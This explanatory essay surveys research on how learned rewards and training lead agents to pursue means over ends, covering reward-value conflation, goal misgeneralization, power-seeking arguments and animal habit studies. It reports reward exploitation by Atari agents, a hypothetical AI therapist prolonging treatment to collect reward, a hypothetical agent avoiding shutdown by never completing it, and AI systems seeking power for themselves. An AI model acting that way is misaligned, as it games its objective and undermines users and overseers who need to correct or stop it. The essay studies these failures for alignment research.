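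Ng and colleagues' rule doesn't directly cover this reward, because novelty depends on what the agent has seen before as well as on where it is. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) addresses this by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its state, so that a potential can depend on how much the agent has learned. The agent learns nothing from static that helps it predict the next image, so watching the screen wouldn't raise such a potential. Marklund and colleagues list the work among many attempts to speed up learning without the bad outcomes.

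Their proof that such rewards do no harm applies most directly to meta-learning, in which training on many tasks improves how the agent learns. The designer still has to choose a measure of knowledge. If the measure counts facts irrelevant to the task, the agent may spend much of its early training collecting them.

### A bicycle that earns more by stopping

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) deals with the problem of the 1998 bicycle without using a potential. The robot learns to ride along a trail to a target zone as fast as it can. It receives information about the ground around it and the edges of the trail, but isn't told where the target zone is, only whether it has reached it. It earns separate rewards for staying on the trail, exploring, and stopping completely in the target zone.

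The designers set the reward for standing still at the target higher than the most the robot can earn by exploring. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and staying on the trail earns 1 per step, exploring earns up to 1 more, and standing at the target earns 2 more. A robot that arrives after 400 steps can earn 400 × 2 + 600 × 3, or 2,600. One that arrives after 500 can earn 2,500, and one that rides for the whole episode can earn 2,000. The robot can therefore earn more by arriving sooner, even though there is no separate reward for speed.

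If standing at the target earned only 0.5 more, arriving after 400 steps would be worth 1,700, and the robot would earn more by continuing to ride. The method works only if the designers know the maximum reward the robot can earn on the way.

Discounting also weakens the attraction of the target. The robot's discount factor is 0.99, so an advantage of 1 per step that lasts indefinitely is worth about 37 when it starts 100 steps away, but only 0.66 when it starts 500 steps away. The designers therefore keep the exploration reward, which provides most of what the robot learns from when it is far from the target.

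## When a reward learned from human choices pays for the means

The designers of the trail-riding bicycle chose every reward by hand. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so designers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. Christiano and colleagues popularised this common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Subgoals can also acquire their own reward this way, because people often choose a thing for what they expect it to lead to.

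Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

### What the usual method leaves out

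The usual method scores each clip by adding up the rewards in it, a total called the partial return. It assumes that people choose between two clips by the soft-max rule, so they are more likely to choose the clip with the higher score. It then fits the reward function by adjusting the rewards until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

The method scores a clip only by the reward collected before the clip ends. In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) describes a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid. Two clips that stop short of the treasure both have a true total of zero, so the method predicts that people will choose between them at random. But people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. The learned reward can fit that preference only if it assigns reward to the squares near the treasure, even though those squares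 are useful only for reaching it.

Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value. They write r for the true reward, V* for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the proxy reward. The proxy conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value, and at 1 it is simply the value. The formula includes c and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

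Value here has no discount factor. The agent runs forever, the designer cares about its average reward per step, and a state's value is the total amount by which rewards from that state onward exceed that average.

### Three states

Their main theorem uses the three-state world from earlier. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal in the middle has −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. At each step the agent can try to move on or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. A move out of the middle state always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

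If M is 20 and ε is 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step. In general, the average per step is ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

Suppose the proxy gives the correct rewards for the common state and the terminal goal but gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1.

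| What the agent does | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always moves | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Goes to the middle state and stays | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the proxy goes to the middle state and stays there, where its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible in this world.

The table leaves out policies that mix these three, such as staying in the middle state for a while and then moving on, but no mixture can have a higher average than the best of the three. A policy's average depends only on the share of time it spends in each state. The shares an agent can achieve form a triangle with these three policies at its corners, so one of the corners always gives the highest average. As the proxy gradually gets worse, the agent keeps the same policy until another corner has a higher average, and then switches abruptly to that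 one.

The jump comes at a low degree of conflation. Measured from the common state, the middle state has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81, since an agent in the middle state receives a reward of −1 and is then one step from a reward of 20. Mixing in a tenth of the value therefore raises the middle state's reward from −1 to about 0.96, so the proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.10. A degree of 0.07 would be enough to make the agent stay in the middle state.

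### How rare the exit has to be

The agent stays in the middle because going for the 20 means a long wait in the common state. Under the proxy in the table, a full circuit earns 21, and staying in the middle earns 1 per step. Staying therefore earns more by the proxy if a circuit takes more than 21 steps on average, which happens when ε is below 1/19. If the agent gets out of the common state one time in ten, a circuit takes 12 steps on average and earns 1.75 per step by the proxy. The agent then keeps moving, and its true average is 1.58, the best possible, even though the proxy's reward for the middle state is still wrong.

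The main theorem generalizes this. If the proxy has at least some fixed degree of conflation, however slight, for all M and ε, then every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The order of those conditions matters. If M is fixed at 20, a degree of conflation below 1/20 does no harm, however rare the exit is. If M is 1,000, the limit falls to 1/1,000. Whether conflation counts as "slight" therefore depends on the size of the prize, and the result is most worrying for very valuable goals that are rarely within reach.

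### From choices to the worst policy

The other two theorems concern the source of the conflation. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends, while the fitting method counts only the rewards. They then consider a person comparing two one-step clips that start in the same state. Because the start is the same, the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches, but the method attributes the whole difference between those values to reward.

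With unlimited data of this kind and enough different comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the person's value function plus a constant. If the person's values are correct, the degree of conflation is 1.

In the three-state world, such a learned reward leads to an average of −1 whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). This condition is weak, since M has to be only slightly above 1.01 when ε is 1/100. When M is 20, the theorem holds even if the agent leaves the common state nine times in ten.

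Unlimited data is a strong assumption. A person following this model would prefer the common state to the middle state only about once in 120 million comparisons, so no real dataset could establish that the gap between them is 18.63. But the agent doesn't need the exact gap. The person would choose the terminal goal over the middle state about 77 per cent of the time, which is easy to measure and implies that its reward is 1.19 higher. Staying in the middle state is then the best policy under the learned reward as long as the middle state's reward exceeds the common state's by more than about 0.012, which a few dozen comparisons would show.

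With longer clips, the rewards inside each clip count for more, and the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect equally bad results in this case, but the third theorem covers only the one-step comparisons.

They name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. The first is that some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. The second is that other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average. They don't prove that every environment with both properties will go wrong, and leave a general theorem to later work.

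### The agent on the ladder

Their main evidence from a real learning system comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated an expert player, then learned from a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips.

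Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, these agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. The reward predicted by the frozen model rose during training while the real score collapsed. A video published with the study shows the Montezuma agent staying at the top of a ladder.

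The agent has to use the ladder to get the key, so reaching the top rung is an instrumental subgoal. Marklund and colleagues take the high predicted reward during the climb as a sign of conflation. They say the game also has both of the properties they describe, because the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

It is less clear that the reward on the ladder came from human foresight. In most of the experiments the labeller was a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, without looking ahead to the key. The frozen models seem to come from those experiments, since Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. They attribute this kind of failure instead to learned rewards that were poorly timed over short intervals. (Van Roy's notes describe the ladder example as a result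 of human choices and credit it to the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, while the published paper credits Ibarz and colleagues.) The example is good evidence of what an agent does when a learned reward function rewards a means, but weak evidence about how the means came to be rewarded.

The less well-known runs with human labels are more informative on that point. The labellers were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, but the reward model learned to reward it, so letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile. Labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant as encouragement, but it produced "reward pits" (the study's term), which trapped agents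 in repetitive behaviour.

Rewarding the means didn't always hurt performance. In Beamrider, agents did better with human labels than with labels based on the score, probably because the labellers rewarded useful intermediate steps.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. If labellers keep comparing clips of the agent's current behaviour, an agent stuck on a ladder soon appears in those clips, and the labels can correct the reward. This depends on labellers recognizing the behaviour as useless, which is easier in an Atari game than in most work people would want an agent to do.

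Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from transcripts of such sessions would probably give positive reward for the one-minute successes. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the next subgoal might need another fix.

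The other case is an agent whose user wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutting down have a high value, so the agent gets a conflated reward for taking them, and it can keep getting that reward only if it never finishes. It therefore stays on even though being off is the goal. This differs from the usual argument that an agent will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

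### The same numbers used as weights

Value causes trouble in these examples only because the agent adds it up over time. In the three-state world, where the learned values are 0, 18.63 and 19.81, using them as desirability weights produces the best policy, while using them as rewards produces the worst. An agent that uses them as weights takes whichever action leads to the higher value on average at the next step. From the middle state, staying leads to 18.63 and moving leads to 19.81, so it moves. From the common state, staying leads to 0 and moving leads to an average of 0.19, so it moves there too.

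Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied a related but much less harmful mistake. They assumed that people judge a clip by how far each action in it falls short of the best one available. This shortfall is measured by the action's optimal advantage, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of acting as well as possible. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

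An agent that receives the exact optimal advantage as its reward still learns the best policy, because the highest possible reward at any step is 0 and the agent gets 0 at every step only by always taking a best action. In the three-state world, staying in the middle would give a reward of −1.19 per step, so the agent would have no reason to stay there. Using the advantage as reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the true value as the potential.

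A learned advantage is only approximate, and some errors change what the agent does. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step until it goes through a door. The advantage of a step towards the door is 0, and the advantage of waiting is −1. If the learned values are both 1.5 too high, they fit every comparison between clips of equal length just as well. But waiting then earns 0.5 per step, so without discounting, a robot that waits forever earns more than one that walks through the door. An error in the other direction can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

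Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, which one did better depended, as predicted, on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round a loop. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where every reward is 0, brought the learned advantages closer to their correct level.

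Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues' work as showing that agents do poorly with approximate advantages. Knox and colleagues call the mistake "not ruinous" on average, but warn that it often biases an agent towards or against finishing. Together, the two papers imply that the outcome depends on what people judge when they compare clips. If they judge where a clip ends up, the learned reward is close to value and can be disastrous, whereas judging how good each decision was gives a reward that is close to advantage and usually works.

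Knox and colleagues also point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems treated each reply as a separate task when they trained on human preferences. The learned number then helps to choose a reply, but the system doesn't try to increase the number's total over a whole conversation. This is closer to using the number as a weight, and it removes the reason to keep returning to a high-scoring subgoal from one reply to the next.

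### Giving anticipation its own term

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different model of how people choose. It scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus the value the person attaches to its last state. The program fits two functions to the choices, one for reward and one for value, and trains the agent only on the reward.

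The choices can separate reward from value because a state's reward counts whenever a clip passes through it, while its value counts only if the clip ends there. When two clips end in the same state, the value cancels and the choice depends on reward alone. Alice's assistant could ask her to compare two weeks of meals, one with vegetables and one with ice cream, that would leave her equally healthy. If she picks the week with ice cream, she was eating the vegetables for her health.

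The person's expectations may be wrong. Someone who mistakenly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer clips in which it goes left. A program that assumes choices reflect advantages, and that the person understands the grid, will infer that they want the robot on the left for its own sake. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the preference to the high value the person mistakenly assigns to the left edge.

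Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Then, if a reward function and a value function together fit all the person's preferences between clips, the reward function ranks complete futures correctly.

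Their test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. That is more than twice as many comparisons as Ibarz and colleagues used for a whole Atari game. Larger values slowed the learning further, and having the clips end in the same state sped it up.

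The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the fitting works but not that real people choose this way. If people judge decisions by their advantage while holding false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models recovers what they want. Van Roy's notes from December 2025 say only that the model "aims to address" the problem, and cite the 2024 paper for it.

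An error of 0.1 may also be too large. Measured in the same way, the proxy that gives the middle state a reward of 1 has an error of only about 0.04, yet an agent trained on it still learns the worst available policy. The average error treats all mistakes alike, but this mistake is in the reward for a state where the agent can stay indefinitely.

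## Agents that went on collecting keys they did not need

In the three-state world, the agent stays in the middle because its reward is wrong. An agent can also pursue a means more than it needs to when its reward is right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on simple video games and testing them on slightly different levels.

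One of the games, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, takes place in mazes with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key does not. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Half the keys in the test mazes were useless, but the agent routinely made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the corner of the screen, where small pictures showed the keys it already held, and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick those up. Koch and colleagues don't report an average number of surplus keys. In a maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, an agent that collected every key would have 3 too many.

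A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah had proposed for when an agent in an unfamiliar situation still acts competently but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. An agent trained on a mistaken reward usually scores well on that reward, but the key collector scored badly on its own reward. The surplus keys earned it nothing, so its behavior was drift rather than gaming, in that its tendency to fetch keys no longer matched how much keys contributed to opening chests.

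### A condition that was always met

Two rules would have worked equally well in training. Under "always fetch", the agent goes to the nearest key until none are left, then to the chests. Under "fetch if needed", it goes to the nearest key only while closed chests outnumber the keys it holds, and otherwise goes to a chest. Under both rules, it opens any chest it passes on the way.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a new version of the game in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. At the start, closed chests outnumber the agent's keys by 10. Each key it picks up reduces the difference by one, while opening a chest leaves the difference unchanged because it uses up one key. With only 3 keys in the maze, the difference never falls below 7, so the agent always has too few keys for the chests that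 are still closed.

The two rules therefore choose the same move at every step and earn the same reward, so no amount of training in these mazes can teach the agent to prefer the right one. Better value estimates wouldn't help either, because the high value for picking up a key was already accurate in training, where each extra key let the agent open another chest.

Which rule the agent learns then depends on which one its network learns most easily. "Always fetch" is simpler, since it doesn't require comparing keys with chests. Koch and colleagues also suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they came more often than the reward but were still correlated with it in training.

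In a test maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the difference starts at 3 and reaches zero when the agent picks up its third key. An agent that fetches only the keys it needs then goes to the chests, while one that always fetches collects seven more keys first. Suppose each key or chest is 10 steps from the last, and the agent passes no chests on the way to the keys. The first agent opens the chests after 40, 50 and 60 steps, and the second opens them after 110, 120 and 130. With a reward of 1 per chest and Koch and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, the first agent earns 2.85 and the second earns 2.66. If the episode ended after 100 steps, the second agent would earn nothing.

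### How many mazes need spare keys

A designer can add mazes with spare keys to the training, but a few may not be enough. If one maze in 100 has 10 keys and 3 chests, and there is no time limit, an agent that always fetches keys loses 0.19 in reward in that maze and nothing in the other 99. That is about 0.07 per cent of its total reward, which is a very weak training signal against collecting unneeded keys.

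Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that goes wrong in only a fraction α of the training levels loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. The theorem proves only that an agent can learn the wrong goal in this way.

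The experiments varied the share of levels that could distinguish the two goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in the keys-and-chests game pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes had spare keys. In a simpler game, where a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese and not to the dish the cheese usually lay on, it was enough for 1 per cent of levels to distinguish the goals.

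They also tried methods that train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When they calculated the best score for each level exactly, the most flexible of these methods worked even if only 1 level in 100,000 could distinguish the goals. But designers usually have to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze with three, the estimate treats opening one as the best possible result, so the method doesn't prioritize that maze. With estimated scores, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

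### What the agent was pursuing

Unlike Eurisko or the MAXQ taxi, the key collector has no separate number for each subgoal. Its network turns the screen image into a move, so we can only infer from its behaviour that it values keys. Koch and colleagues describe it as trying to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They attribute a goal to an agent whenever this helps to predict what it does, without assuming that the network stores the goal.

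The behavior also fits other descriptions. The agent may collect the keys first and open the chests afterwards, in which case keys are still a means to opening chests, but the agent collects more than it needs. A maze with keys and no chests could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent ignored the keys there, its tendency to fetch them would still depend on chests, though too crudely. If it collected them as usual, the tendency would no longer depend on what keys are for.

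In CoinRun, another of the games, the agent seems to fail because of a habit of moving right. It starts at the left and runs past obstacles to a coin, which in training is always at the far right. When Koch and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent's value estimates were highest just before the wall, but all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

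In this kind of agent, the value estimates help to train the policy but don't choose the actions, so the estimates and the policy can favour different things. The estimates favoured the wall, while the policy favoured moving right, and a visible coin made no clear difference to the estimates. The key collector's value estimates therefore wouldn't be enough to establish what it pursues. However, a habit of moving in one direction wouldn't explain its behaviour well, because the keys are in different places in each maze.

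Varying the coin's position in training corrected the CoinRun agent, even when the coin stayed within one part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later went for coins wherever they were.

The key collector goes to the corner of the screen even though it can't get another key there, so it may be drawn to anything that looks like a key. Changing only the appearance of the pictures in the corner would test this.

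Visual preferences can also be more arbitrary than they seem. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this kind of preference to agents detecting the goal through one arbitrary colour channel of the image. Retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

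The network might also lack the capacity to compare keys with chests. The 2025 experiments count against this, because the same network learned to handle spare keys once a tenth of its training mazes contained them. But that network received a simplified grid showing where everything was, whereas Koch and colleagues' network worked from the screen image.

Looking inside the network could narrow down the explanations further. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, cite 2023 work by Mini and colleagues that found circuits behind a maze-solving agent's motivation. In the key collector, researchers could look for activity that tracks the nearest key and check whether it weakens as fewer chests remain. They could then raise or lower that activity and see whether the agent changes course.

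### Goals left over from earlier training

In their own experiments, Brown and Young studied what an agent pursues after training on one goal and then another. Their agents searched small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then retrained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents. They trained another 190 with an unrewarded second object in some of the mazes.

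Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been a goal, for 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in their training determined how they should choose between objects in unfamiliar pairs. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving aside near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

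Retraining didn't erase the earlier goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited its preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

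Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each object's score comes from its colour and shape. Training raises the goal's score towards a target and divides the increase between its colour and shape. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 2 and the increase is divided equally.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
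| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that has learned the red diamond already gives red a score of 1, so the red cross starts halfway to the target and the cross shape gains only 0.5. The order matters only when the goals share a feature, as Brown and Young also observed. In their full model, some features can gain faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Shapes generally gained more than colours, and crosses gained the most. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, gained the least.

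The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the favoured object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where zero is perfect. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, so including the earlier goal improved the predictions much more than including which goal came first.

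The model also worked on a kind of training it hadn't been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it scored 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

All the agents used one type of network in one kind of maze, and each came from a single training run. The objects were themselves rewarded goals, so the study doesn't show that an agent keeps pursuing a means after the end has changed. In the two-stage training without a second object, the later mazes contained only the new goal. The agent's preference for the old goal lasted because having it never reduced the agent's reward. If a tendency to fetch keys works the same way, retraining the agent on tasks without keys may not remove it.

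### When the means is power

A key is useful only for opening a chest, but money, access and computing power are useful for many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, though only as a means to reward. The theorem describes the best policies for a reward function, not what an agent learns when trained on it.

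Alex Turner has since argued that training could also lead AI systems to seek power as an end in itself. People will train these systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as access to a computer. Each success strengthens the parts of the network that produced it, including those that gained the power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that these parts will come to favour gaining power for the AI itself, not just for the user's benefit.

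Critics have replied that this sounds like ordinary instrumental behaviour. An agent that faces many unpredictable tasks benefits from keeping some money or computing time in reserve, even if it can't say what for, much as people buy insurance. The critics add that any agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts in response to a signal without any reasoning, but the movement still serves a purpose. Turner answers that the claim is about the whole agent, which would seek power even when no larger plan called for it.

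The two views are hard to tell apart by behaviour. Turner predicts that AI agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek it in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. The critics expect the same from an agent with useful rules of thumb. A version of the spare-key test might distinguish the views better. Researchers could give an agent a task in which more access takes effort to get and clearly won't help, now or later. An agent that treats access as a means should decline it, at least if it understands the task.

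The key collector supports one step in Turner's argument. Koch and colleagues rewarded only the final goal, and the agent still learned to collect keys as a means to it, without learning when to stop. But it learned this in mazes where it could never have too many keys. An AI system trained on a wide range of tasks would probably meet some in which extra power was useless, and in the 2025 experiments, making extra keys useless in about one maze in ten was enough to correct the agents. How much such tasks would help depends on how much the agent loses by holding extra power. If it loses almost nothing by keeping spare money or access, it has little reason to learn to do without them.

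Keys are also one kind of object, visible on the screen, whereas power can take forms as different as a password, a budget or control of a machine. An agent might learn to collect too much of one form without learning to seek the others.

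## Learned desire in animals and people

A maze with keys and no chests would help show whether the key collector still treats keys as a means of opening chests. Psychologists have run a similar test on animals, called outcome devaluation, since the early 1980s. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal keeps working. The test can distinguish an animal that works because it wants the food from one that works only because working has brought food before.

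### A lever and a spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then put the lever out of reach, let the rats eat one of the foods, and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such meals, the rats ate much less of that food. Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

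If pressing had still delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Rats that had learned to avoid the second food served as a control. They had been just as ill, so illness alone would have affected both groups equally.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than the rats that had come to dislike the other food. They hadn't touched the lever since falling ill, so a stored weight for pressing would not have changed. They must have combined two facts, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, much as the chest agent does when it recomputes the key's weight from a model.

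Long training changed the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after the food was devalued if they had earned it 100 times, but not if they had earned it 500 times. The second group kept working for food they no longer wanted, which psychologists call a habit. On the usual interpretation, practice shifts control from a recomputed weight to a stored one, which becomes outdated when the food loses its value.

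Besides practice, drugs and the available choices can affect whether habits form. Nelson and Killcross found in 2006 that rats given amphetamine before training formed habits after much less practice. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained with two levers, each for a different food, still responded to devaluation after long training, while rats with a single lever did not. Like the rats with two levers, an agent that schedules subgoals always has another option to compare. Habits may therefore affect how an animal carries out a subgoal more than which subgoal it picks.

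### Why habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of long training in people. Their volunteers pressed buttons for snacks on one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing for it.

Later attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation mostly failed. De Wit and colleagues found no such effect in any of the five experiments they published in 2018. Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories and found no overall effect of training length.

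People may still form habits that these experiments don't detect. Three days of pressing buttons is far less practice than years of reaching for a phone, and volunteers who notice that they no longer want a snack have time to stop. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues gave people several days of practice at matching symbols to keys, then changed some of the matches. People pressed the new key when they had time to think, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer very quickly.

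Hardwick's result suggests that a stored response can survive even when people usually override it. But pressing the wrong key in a hurry is very different from pursuing a goal that no longer serves a purpose. The evidence that practice alone makes people pursue a means regardless of its worth is weaker than popular accounts of habit suggest.

### When the body's needs change

The worth of a food also depends on what the body needs. In 1992, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. When he later tested them hungry, without giving food for pressing, they pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rats had to find out what the food was like in that state before hunger could raise the weight of pressing.

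Desire for salt seems to work differently. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes animals that disliked very salty water but sought it as soon as they were short of salt, a state they had never been in before. In a 2013 version by Robinson and Berridge, a metal lever appeared just before a squirt of salty water entered a rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. Once drugs had made them crave salt, they approached and nibbled the lever, although they had never enjoyed the salty taste.

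These results may not conflict. Balleine measured how much effort rats put into an action, while Robinson and Berridge measured how attractive rats found an object that signalled salt. Rats could have separate weights for the action and the object, and only the object's weight would then adjust without new experience.

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* proposes a way for a weight to adjust this fast. The animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up according to its current needs:

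V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

Here V₁ might predict salt and V₂ sugar, and each w is how much the animal currently wants that reward. Suppose the animal expects 9 units of salt in one place and 8 units of sugar in another. If it dislikes salt, with a w of −1, and its w for sugar is 1, the two places are worth −9 and 8, so it goes for the sugar. When it runs short of salt and its w for salt rises to 2, the place with salt becomes worth 18, and the animal goes there instead without relearning anything.

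The formula holds only for a fixed policy. If the animal has always turned away from the salty place, then from a distance it correctly predicts that it will get no salt, and multiplying that prediction by a larger weight still gives zero. The salty place can become attractive again only where the animal has learned to expect salt. Some readers of the essay attribute the salt result to planning instead, with the animal imagining the salt and how it would feel. The essay replies that even insects adjust their behaviour to hunger, and they lack the brain structures that planning in mammals seems to require.

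Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss a theory in which reward comes from the animal's needs. The animal has a desired state, and anything that brings it closer to that state is rewarding. For example, an animal that lacks 3 units of water and 1 of food is √10, or 3.16, from its desired state. A unit of water reduces the distance to 2.24, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, so water is the better reward. After three units of water, a fourth would be punishing because it would take the animal further from its desired state.

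### Coins that animals handled like food

Animal trainers had met the same problem before rats were seen nibbling a metal lever. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961), who trained animals for shows and exhibits, describe teaching a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse over time, although it brought no food.

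Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each meal. At first they did this quickly. After weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. The Brelands made the pigs hungrier, but the behaviour grew stronger. In the end, a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day.

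A coin in this task is only a means, like the chest agent's key. According to JoVE's *Instinctive drift*, the raccoon behaved as it did because the coins had so often come before food that they had become a substitute for it. If so, the raccoon had learned to value the coins themselves, and this interfered with getting the food.

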